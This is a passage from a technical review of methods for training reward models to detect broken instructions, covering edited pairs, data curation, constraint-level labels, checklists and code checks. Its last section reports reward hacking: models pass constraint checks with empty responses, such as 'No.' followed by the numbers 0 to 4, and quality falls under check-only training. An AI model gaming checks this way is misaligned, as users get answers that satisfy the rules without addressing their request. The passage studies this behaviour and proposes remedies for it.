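Published experiments with edited responses mostly teach reward models what to ignore. *DynaCF* (2026) edits surface cues in the chosen response while keeping its main content, then adjusts each pair's weight in Bradley–Terry training based on how sensitive the reward model is to the edits. *DynaCF* trains models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset. The edits don't change whether a response complies with the constraint, so they can weaken a preference for style but give the model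 no examples of violations.

As a baseline for their own method, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five existing reward models on ordinary preference data mixed with pairs of responses in which they had changed one attribute, such as length or confidence. These are closer to matched pairs, but average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose only from 52.5% to 54.5%, and one model got slightly worse. This is weak evidence against using matched pairs to teach constraints, since the amount and quality of the rewrites may matter a great deal, but it suggests that fine-tuning a trained model on such pairs doesn't guarantee a large gain.

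*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) argues for small edits when the instruction concerns the steps of an argument. Training on a complete compliant solution treats it as the only right answer, though many others would also comply. Rewarding the solution as a whole penalises every step even when only one breaks the instruction. A small edit changes only the part that breaks it. But the method trains the language model directly, so the paper doesn't show what a reward model would learn from the same edits.

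Developers can also produce almost matched pairs with little effort. For an instruction with five constraints, *Instructions are all you need* (2025) generated one response using only the first constraint, another using the first two, and so on. The language model was therefore given the last constraint for the fifth response but not the fourth. The two responses also differ in wording, and the fourth may satisfy the last constraint by luck, for example by staying under 25 words. A developer would need to check for this before labelling the fifth response as better.

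None of these papers reports training a reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they violate a constraint, then testing it on constraints absent from its training data. The case for such pairs therefore rests on the argument above, not on a measured gain in instruction following.

### What did curating 40 million pairs achieve?

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the strongest available test of whether cleaner labels on whole responses are enough. It kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million after two stages of curation.

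The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model wrote the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then used these notes to check the labels. They could use search engines, language models and code execution, but they had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers called these labels "gold" and used them for validation.

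They trained a reward model on "silver" labels from language models and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched for unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct label, the search returned up to 8 similar pairs when $p$ was 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, otherwise. A correct answer with $p = 0.9$ therefore led to one new pair. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

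The second stage involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in the dataset without further checks. If it disagreed, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. About 5 million pairs passed a consistency check that used this separate model.

Like other filters, this procedure can preserve the errors that matter most for small violations. If the reward model misses "however", the procedure accepts a wrong label for B unchecked and sends a correct label for A back to language models that may also miss the word. The first stage helps somewhat because a guideline written for the pair can mention the ban, but that stage covered only a small fraction of the data.

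To see how much the annotators' working conditions mattered, the researchers compared three versions of human curation, starting from the same seed model.

| Information and tools available to annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels (seed model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two responses only | 71.4 |
| Also the notes and guideline | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

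The 0.4-point gain in the second row could be noise, since reward models trained on the three subsets before curation already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the full procedure is much larger, and it fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that people give errors more weight after working through a list of them.

Other ablations also favour careful labelling. Curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points with human curation. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the seed model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, so they don't show which step, if any, improved the recognition of constraints.

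For constraints, the most useful comparison is between the first and second generations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The score on the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2 rose from 42.5% to 66.2% (from 68 to 106 of the 160 prompts). This difference is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Better and more plentiful preference data can clearly help a reward model recognise a broken constraint, even when each label covers a whole response.

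But the same data helped the other six models much less. The Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, for example, both scored 45.6%, hardly better than earlier reward models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model may have had a more suitable starting point. The data may also have suited it unusually well, since the first stage selected pairs that a particular reward model got wrong. In either case, the curated labels were not enough by themselves.

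Part of the high score could come from constraints the model saw in training. The training pairs come from more than 40 public sources, some of which may contain the kind of rules RewardBench 2 tests, such as word bans, length limits and others that a program can check. A model could learn a separate penalty for each familiar type of rule without learning to penalize broken instructions in general. The same model ranks about 57% of pairs correctly on IF-RewardBench, which has a broader mix of constraints.

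The lower figure is probably the better guide to practical use. Wen and colleagues found that judges' scores on IF-RewardBench correlated more strongly with how well they picked the best of several responses than their scores on earlier benchmarks did. Some of that advantage arises because the best-of-several test also measured compliance with constraints. But judging compliance is the ability in question here, and Skywork-V2-8B's 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs shows that a reward model can largely resist style and still judge compliance poorly.

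### Which responses should annotators compare?

Developers often build preference pairs by generating $N$ responses to a prompt, having a judge pick the best, and pairing it with a random one or the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Let $F(y)$ be the share of generated responses that rank no higher than $y$. If the rejected response is an independent random draw and each exact response is rare, their result simplifies to

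$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

The learned reward keeps the true order of the responses, and a larger $N$ widens the margins. If $F$ is 0.52 for the edited copy of B and 0.50 for B, the margin between them is 0.04 when $N$ is 2, 0.27 when $N$ is 8 and 2.5 when $N$ is 64.

But a larger $N$ also makes such comparisons rarer. The best response comes from the bottom 52% with probability $0.52^N$, which is 27% for two responses, 0.5% for eight and practically zero for 64. With a large $N$, the edited copy would hardly ever win in the training data. Because of this trade-off between margin and connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck.

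They also show that the margin between two responses grows with the share of generated responses that rank between them. A developer could widen the margin for a small violation by generating more responses of intermediate compliance, as the method with one to five constraints roughly does. This assumes that the judge identifies the best response. If the judge overlooks "however", $F$ measures the quality of the writing, and a larger $N$ only strengthens the mistaken preference for B. The paper's experiments test the predictions about $N$ and the mix of responses, but not whether the judge recognizes constraints.

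A developer can also generate many responses and pay for labels on only a few pairs. Ten responses to a prompt give 45 possible pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by how much they should improve the final language model after DPO. Their criterion depends on an information matrix. In a logistic model, a pair with predicted margin $u$ contributes

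$$\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))\; g\,g^\top$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. The first factor is largest, at 0.25, when the outcome is uncertain. The second shows which directions the pair can teach. For a matched pair, $g$ is short, so the pair contributes little information in total, but nearly all of it concerns the violation.

Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match in form, and their designs needed fewer labels than common alternatives on film reviews and on Anthropic's HH data. They report general performance but not constraint accuracy. Their criterion for selecting pairs weights information by its effect on average reward, so a constraint that appears in one prompt in 10,000 would have almost no influence on the selection unless the developer deliberately includes more such prompts.

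### Learning how much each pair should count

A developer can reweight existing pairs instead of choosing new ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small, trusted set of target pairs. They calculate how a slight change in the weight of each training pair would affect the trained model's loss on the target set, then adjust the weights and repeat.

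Their main test used about 155,000 votes from a chatbot comparison site as training data and a set of pairs on science, mathematics and coding as the target. Learned weights lowered the loss on held-out target pairs from 0.663 to 0.557, which means the model's typical confidence in the correct label rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. In almost all cases, the weights also undid the harm from mixing in votes that the site had flagged as coming from bots. A formula that predicts weights from a pair's text, learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, still helped in training a model with 7 billion.

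The same method could use pairs whose compliance was checked by a program as its target set, and it might not need many. When Driss and colleagues divided a fixed supply of target pairs between training and setting the weights, they got the best results by reserving 250 for the weights. They also prove, in a simplified linear setting, that a small target set can identify the correctly labelled part of a dataset with systematic errors if there are enough correct examples.

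That condition could be a problem for a forbidden word. If one pair in 10,000 is relevant, a dataset of 155,000 contains about 16. If annotators labelled 56% of these in favour of the violation, only about 7 are correct. The method can give those 7 more weight and ignore the rest, but it can't supply new examples. It also can't reverse a wrong label, because its weights are never negative. The tests cover specialised subjects, bots and machine-written labels, but they don't measure constraint accuracy.

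### Removing style from the score

*Patterning in Practice* instead weights training pairs to make a reward model worse on RM-Bench's easy pairs and better on its hard ones. The researchers estimate each training pair's susceptibility, which is how much the loss on each group of benchmark pairs would change if that training pair had more weight. They then solve for the weights that produce the desired change and retrain the model. About 5% of training pairs get a negative weight, and for these the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses.

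Other methods don't change the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looks for neurons whose activity varies with five surface features, and replaces that activity with its median value when the model scores a response. The paper compares this with subtracting a fixed penalty per character and with statistically estimating and removing the effect of length. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench before and after each change.

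| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility weights, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 73.6% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Susceptibility weights, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% → 82.0% | 42.4% → 52.6% |
| Penalty per character | FsfairX | 88.4% → 82.4% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
| Statistical length correction | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Neuron replacement | FsfairX | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |
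| Neuron replacement | GRM 2B | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |

The large gains on hard pairs come with losses on easy ones. The length correction overshoots so far that its model does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which means it now favours plain responses. Replacing neurons avoids this trade-off, but it barely changes the score on hard pairs and makes one of the two models slightly worse.

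Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both intervene at the last step, where the reward model multiplies its representation of the response, $h$, by a vector of weights, $w$. Fein and colleagues find a direction $p$ that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and remove it from $h$. The new score is

$$w^\top\big(h - (p^\top h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w^\top p)\,p\big)^\top h$$

The right-hand side shows that removing the direction from the weights has the same effect. Liu and colleagues edit the weights this way, but they learn the directions differently, vary the strength of the edit, and choose which edits a new dataset needs without using its labels. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs across five reward models, and by 18 points on the pairs from chatbot votes. Fein and colleagues found that their method reduced length, hedging and position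 biases, but not sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

These papers all measure resistance to style or general performance, and none reports a separate score for constraints in its main results. The average score on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 or 4.3 points with the susceptibility weights, depending on the target. One of the benchmark's six parts covers precise instructions.

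Reducing style bias may not help much with constraints. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the three-target weights removed nearly all the effect of style. Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5% and hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but accuracy on pairs with matched styles only rose from 73.2% to 74.3%. The model stopped preferring the richer style without becoming noticeably better at recognising the better content. Skywork-V2-8B's low score on IF-RewardBench also supports this doubt, because the paired responses there differ little in style. Debiasing might help Skywork-V2-8B rank A above B, where style matters, but only to the extent that it already penalises the "however".

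Removing style can do harm, because the user may have asked for a surface feature. Shinoda and colleagues suppress five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words that a response has in common with the prompt. A reward model needs length to check a word limit and bold text to check a ban on bold text. If the user asks for a particular word, sharing that word with the prompt is a sign of compliance. Training on *Patterning in Practice*'s three-target weights had a similar side effect on safety. On harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44 points, and the researchers traced much of this drop to training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

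In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the treatment of style depend on the prompt. Their reward model lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, writes criteria based on the material ones, and picks a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them, and meeting an explicit constraint counts as material. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, the best result in their comparison, but they left out Skywork-V2-8B, which averages 92.8%. They also tested on RewardBench and on general language-model performance, but not on constraints separately.

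Their training examples still depend on the original labels. A large language model writes the lists and verdicts, and the researchers discard every example whose verdict disagrees with the human choice. If an annotator overlooked the "however" and chose B, this filter removes the examples in which the model detected the word and ranked A first.

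## What do separate labels for each constraint add?

If an annotator overlooks the "however" in response B and votes for B, the mistake can't be detected from the label. A constraint-level label records only whether one response meets one constraint. People or programs can provide such a label for every constraint in the prompt, and B's better writing doesn't affect which label is correct.

### One label or four

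For A and B, the preference scheme produces one label: A is better. The constraint scheme produces four.

| | Exactly three bullets | No "however" |
|---|---|---|
| A | met | met |
| B | met | broken |

A classifier then takes a response $y$ and a single constraint $c$, and returns the probability $f(y,c)$ that the response meets it. With $z = 1$ for "met" and $z = 0$ for "broken", the usual loss is the binary cross-entropy:

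$$\ell = -z\log f(y,c) - (1-z)\log\big(1-f(y,c)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained classifier gives "met" a probability of 0.7 in all four cases. The loss is 0.357 for each "met" label and 1.204 for the "broken" one, so the largest correction is to B's score on the ban.

With a preference label, any difference between A and B could explain the choice. With separate labels, B gets "met" for the bullets and "broken" for the ban, although its length, detail and tone are the same for both labels. A classifier that judged B only by its style would return the same probability for both constraints, and its average loss on the two labels could not fall below 0.693. To do better, it has to use the wording of the constraint. The label still doesn't show which word broke the ban. If every response with a forbidden "however" also rambled, the classifier could predict "broken" equally well from the rambling.

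The classifier also has a natural cut-off, because adding a constant to all the classifier's outputs changes the cross-entropy. A reward model has no such cut-off. A well-trained classifier can therefore classify B without comparing it to A.

Overlooking the word also affects the two schemes differently. In a preference comparison, an annotator who misses the "however" tends to vote for B. If asked whether each response avoids the word, the same annotator marks both as compliant, so the labels tie instead of favoring B. Suppose annotators catch the violation with probability $q$ and report one that isn't there with probability $a$. Given enough data, the classifier returns $1-q$ for B and $1-a$ for A, so A scores higher whenever $q > a$. (This calculation is original, and its rates are assumed.)

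With $q = 0.2$ and $a = 0.03$, the classifier gives A 0.97 and B 0.80, so it ranks A first. A 3% false-alarm rate is plausible, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have raised false alarms about formatting roughly that often. With preference labels at the same noticing rate, B comes out ahead with 56% of the votes. But the classifier's 0.80 for B is still above 0.5, so a developer who used it as a yes-or-no check would pass B. The classifier can still rank the two responses correctly when annotators overlook far too many violations for the check to work.

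### Combining the judgements

Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each response. The simplest is the average of the judgements $r_i$ on the $k$ constraints:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

With correct judgements, A gets 1 and B gets 0.5. If the prompt had five constraints and B broke only the ban, B would get 0.8, so the penalty for one violation shrinks as the number of constraints grows.

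An all-or-nothing reward, like the one in *AM-Thinking-v1*, keeps the full penalty for any violation but often gives the language model nothing to learn from. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, learns from differences between the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. If a model meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, independently, only 17% of its responses meet all five. All the responses in a group of five would then get zero about 40% of the time.

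Neither reward reflects writing quality. Both A and the edited copy of B are compliant, and the copy is better written, but it only ties with A.

### Marking errors where they occur

Much of this work goes back to *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators read answers to factual questions and marked three types of error: irrelevant or repetitive material, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. They seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence was false. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge clauses, another to judge sentences and a third to judge whole answers for completeness. The same group of annotators also compared whole answers, and the researchers used those comparisons to train an ordinary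 preference-based reward model.

The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the preference model. Both models learned from pairs with the same loss, and each annotation task took about six minutes per question, so the comparison is fair in those respects. But the models predicted different judgements, and annotators agreed less about overall quality than about specific errors, so noisier test labels may explain part of the gap. The result shows that a narrow judgement is easier to predict than an overall preference, but not that it makes a better reward.

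The language models trained on these rewards give more direct evidence. Annotators compared answers to 200 questions and rated the model trained with fine-grained rewards better overall on 61, worse on 49 and tied on 90. That difference could easily be due to chance. On completeness alone, the model won 39 comparisons and lost 19, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Using three reward models added only about 1% to the training time.

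In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used the same toxicity detector, with no preference labels, to reward either whole responses or individual sentences. The reward for a sentence was the fall in the detector's score when that sentence was added:

$$r_j = \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \text{tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

When these rewards are added up, every score except the first and last cancels, so the total differs from the whole-response reward only by a constant. The language model therefore got the same information about the whole response, plus where the toxicity arose. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. This is good evidence that locating a fault helps the language model learn, although the detector had to score each response several times. The result doesn't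 show how a reward model learns to recognise the fault.

### Labels that need no annotator

*Instructions are all you need* gets its labels from the series of responses described earlier, each written with one more constraint than the last. For each added constraint, the response written with it gets the label "met", and the previous response, written without it, gets "broken". GPT-4o wrote the constraints, which range from tone and persona to word counts and required words.

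A "met" label is wrong if the model fails to follow the new constraint. A "broken" label is wrong if the previous response happens to meet the constraint, which would be common when the constraint forbids a word. Suppose the constraint bans "however", and only 10% of summaries written without the ban contain it. The method would then mislabel 90% of the "broken" examples, which is 45% of all labels. If the summaries written with the ban never use the word, the classifier would still learn to score a summary without "however" at about 0.53 and one with it at almost 0. It would again rank the two correctly, though it would see few examples of the violation.

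Using 14,058 labelled examples, the researchers trained classifiers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on a held-out tenth of the data was 85.3% with automatic labels and 86.1% with manual labels. With about 1,400 test examples, each figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference could therefore easily be chance, but a real gain of two points could also go undetected.

How much we can learn about noise from this result depends on how many automatic labels were wrong. Three computer science students ranked the responses in 50 groups, and their rankings agreed with the automatic order on about 97% of pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.94). But a response can follow more constraints than the previous one and still break the newest constraint. In the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met only about 80% of the constraints in the benchmark CFBench, so if a similar model wrote the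 training responses, the label error rate could be well above 3%.

Even an error rate of 10% should do little damage, since by the formula for random flips it has about the same effect as losing 36% of the data. The experiment therefore suggests that constraint-level labels can tolerate modest noise, but violations may be overlooked too often for that result to apply. The experiment also didn't test whether preference labels with the same error rate would have done worse.

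The researchers compared their classifier with a Bradley–Terry reward model, as did Ren, He and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond the Trade-off*, an earlier paper by largely the same team. On 50 groups of responses to prompts with five constraints, the classifier's ranking had a tau of 0.612 against human rankings, compared with 0.488 for the Bradley–Terry model. With four constraints, the gap was smaller (0.627 against 0.593).

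The next table shows the results of training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with these reward models. It also includes QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model used as a judge. Each score is the share of prompts on which the trained model met every requirement under that benchmark's rules.

| Source of reward | IFEval (loose) | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.7% | 36.0% | 41.7% |
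| Bradley–Terry model, 7B | 65.6% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Classifier, 7B, with code checks | 71.7% | 42.0% | 49.1% |
| Classifier, 7B, without code checks | 67.5% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B, one verdict per response | 69.9% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B, one verdict per constraint | 72.5% | 46.0% | 51.1% |

The Bradley–Terry model and the classifier have the same number of parameters and run at about the same speed, but it isn't clear whether they learned from the same examples or whether the Bradley–Terry run used code checks. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the classifier alone, which leads by 7.3 points on FollowBench and by 1.9 on IFEval, which is within sampling error, and ties it on CFBench.

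The last two rows are easier to interpret because they use the same judge. When QwQ-32B gave one verdict per response, the reward was 1 only if the response met every constraint. Averaging separate verdicts for each constraint raised the scores by 1.0 to 5.3 points. Part of the benefit of constraint-level rewards therefore comes from crediting partial compliance, even when the judge is no better at recognising violations. QwQ-32B took about 37 seconds per group of five responses, compared with 0.3 seconds for the classifier.

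### Checklists and rubrics

A developer can also skip training a reward model and have a strong language model judge each requirement. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* generated checklists for 130,000 real chatbot requests. A language model read each request and responses of varying quality, then wrote yes-or-no questions about how a response could fail and weighted each question from 0 to 100.

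A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then scored each response on each question from 0 to 100. Where a program could check the requirement, the researchers averaged the judge's score with the program's score of 0 or 100. If the judge missed the "however" and gave B 90 for avoiding it, the program's 0 would lower that score to 45. If B also got 100 for the bullets and the two requirements had equal weight, its overall score would be 72.5.

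The researchers kept the 40% of response pairs with the largest difference on any single question. This suits fine-grained violations because A and B could differ sharply on the ban but only slightly on everything else. They then used DPO to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the preferred and rejected responses from these pairs.

As noted earlier, the checklist avoided the drop in IFEval that the reward models caused. The table gives results on three other benchmarks. FollowBench measures how often the model meets every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates on general requests, adjusted for style in Arena-Hard and for length in AlpacaEval.

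| Judge of the training pairs | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 71.4% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| Skywork, 27B | 69.5% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 70.4% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| 72B judge without checklist | 70.3% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
| 72B judge with checklist and code | 75.3% | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The checklist did best on constraints, and Skywork did best on general quality. All the tuned models used the same requests and training method, but the checklist judge was much larger than either reward model, and its score for each question was the average of 25 scores. Scoring the whole set took about four days on eight H100 processors.

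The judge without a checklist was the same 72-billion-parameter model, so size doesn't explain the difference. It also gave 25 scores, but for each response rather than for each question. Code doesn't explain most of the checklist's five-point lead on FollowBench, since the checklist still scored 73.8% without code. The longer evaluation may explain some of the lead, because the checklist version used more computation.

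Checklist scores predicted the labels in RewardBench less accurately than Skywork did, with 71.4% against 93.0% on safety and 88.5% against 98.1% on reasoning. A reward model can therefore be better at predicting preferences and still be worse for training a language model to meet constraints.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) goes further by training the judge. Its method generates a rubric for each complex instruction, trains a verifier to apply the rubrics, and uses the verifier's feedback for reinforcement learning. The paper reports a significant improvement in instruction following. That improvement is for the whole method, and the effect of the rubrics can't be separated from the effect of the reinforcement learning, so it isn't direct evidence that constraint-level labels beat preference labels.

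### Adding code checks to a preference score

Peng and colleagues keep the preference-based reward model and add checks to it. Their system, RewardAgent, has a language model read the request and decide which checks it needs. For constraints, the model lists those that code can test, writes a Python program for each, and corrects any program that fails to run. A separate component checks facts. The final reward is

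$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score and each $a_i$ is the result of one kind of check. For constraints, $a_i$ is the share of programs that the response passes.

Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1. With the preference scores from the first example, 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, the check adds 1 to A and 0.5 to B, so both score 2.0. If the prompt had five checkable constraints and B broke one, B would win 2.3 to 2.0. Adding a check therefore doesn't guarantee that a response with a violation ranks lower, because the outcome depends on the scale of the preference scores and the number of constraints.

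The code checks nevertheless produced the large gain on single violations described earlier. An ablation shows that the gain came from the checks rather than from consulting another model. The full system ranked 75.5% of all IFBench pairs correctly. When GPT-4o mini scored the response directly instead of writing code, the figure fell to 60.4%, slightly below the 62.9% for the reward model ArmoRM alone.

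The researchers also used a version of RewardAgent built from open models to choose training pairs for Zephyr-7B, a small language model. Either ArmoRM or RewardAgent picked the best and worst of eight Zephyr responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Zephyr scored 58.2% on IFEval after training on RewardAgent's choices and 52.7% after training on ArmoRM's. On CELLO, another test of complex instructions, the scores were 65.7% and 58.1%. When the candidate responses came from several models, the model trained on RewardAgent's choices scored only 0.8 points higher on IFEval and 0.7 points lower on CELLO. Each comparison used the same candidate responses and trained the same model, but RewardAgent needed additional language models and more computation.

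### Constraints that are hard to separate or judge

A constraint-level reward can only reflect the constraints on the list. If the model that writes the list leaves out the ban on "however", A and B get the same score, just as if every annotator had overlooked the word.

The checklist study compared lists that a language model wrote from the request alone with lists based on sample responses. The request-only lists more often combined several requirements in one question. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they scored 68 out of 100 for testing one thing at a time, compared with 90 for the response-based lists. Tuning a model with the request-only lists lowered its score on IFEval's strict check by three points, to 69.5%, while tuning with the response-based lists caused no drop.

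Some constraints also lack a clear yes-or-no answer. Wu and colleagues' relevance model was right about only 69.6% of clauses. All 20 of the errors they examined involved background information that a reader could reasonably call either useful or irrelevant. "Write with a funny tone" has the same problem. IF-RewardBench showed that even people using a checklist often disagree with the reference judgements.

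Using the classifier's probability instead of a yes or no helps a little. When Ren and colleagues replaced the probabilities with zeros and ones, the trained model's score fell from 71.7% to 69.9% on IFEval and from 49.1% to 47.1% on FollowBench. But a probability of 0.6 that a response is funny may only reflect that people disagree about it or that the automatic labels conflict. It doesn't mean the response is 60% as funny as it should be.

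Repeated scoring can reduce the noise in a judge's verdicts, but it takes more time. Cutting the checklist judge from 25 scores per question to five reduced the time from 92 hours to 40, and the judge worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation.

### Compliant responses that don't answer the request

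Three one-word bullets would pass both checks in the running example, so a reward based only on those checks would score them as highly as A. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* found such responses from leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation. When the researchers added a constraint requiring exactly five numbers in the response, the model returned "No." followed by the numbers 0 to 4. This response passed the check, but the quality rating fell from 9.33 to 2.00 out of 10.

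Training on the checks makes this more common. The researchers trained five versions of small language models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the share of checks passed as the reward. Their average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on the other IFBench, which tests language models, but the average quality of their answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training. Some loss of quality might be unavoidable because awkward constraints can make good writing harder, but the constraints alone can't explain this loss. The decline was largest for constraints on individual words, where compliance had also risen most.

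The proposed remedy, CALIF, uses the language model as it was before training to estimate whether a response still answers the request. CALIF measures the average log-probability of the response's tokens given the request without its constraints. A response that hardly addresses the request should have a low average. Simply rewarding high probability doesn't work because it encourages repetition. In one model, this reward increased the average length from 485 to 1,677 tokens and lowered quality from 3.98 to 1.91.

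CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt. The original model writes one response with the constraints and one without them, and their average log-probabilities given the bare request, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the limits. If $v$ is the share of checks that a new response passes and $\ell$ is its average log-probability, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

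A response within the limits that passes no checks also gets zero. Suppose the limits on average log-probability are −1.6 and −1.2, and that A is at −1.4 and B is at −1.3. Then A gets 1.1 and B gets 0.6. A response of three one-word bullets at −5.9 gets 1.0, and a repetitive response at −0.7 gets zero. The bonus is too small to put B above the bullets, which are compliant but empty, but it can put A above them.

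With CALIF, average compliance rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. On prompts where a model went from failing the checks to passing them, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under the checks alone. On three broader benchmarks with written criteria, including the one from *AdvancedIF*, the models beat their untrained versions on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 under the checks alone.

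However, CALIF raised compliance less than half as much. Some of the difference came from responses like the five numbers, so losing that part may not matter. Penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point is a simpler remedy, but it was much less effective. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left compliance at 23.0%, compared with 22.2% before training and 28.8% with CALIF.

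The researchers also tried adding a bonus for responses that a language model judged to be good. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a quality of 5.43 and a compliance of 26.9%, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% for CALIF. The judge used the same scoring instructions as the evaluation, which favours the bonus method on quality, and it needs more memory and computation than CALIF. Checklist rewards had a similar problem, because models gave an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers who used checklists added one question to each, with the maximum weight, asking whether the response directly addresses the request and suits its context.
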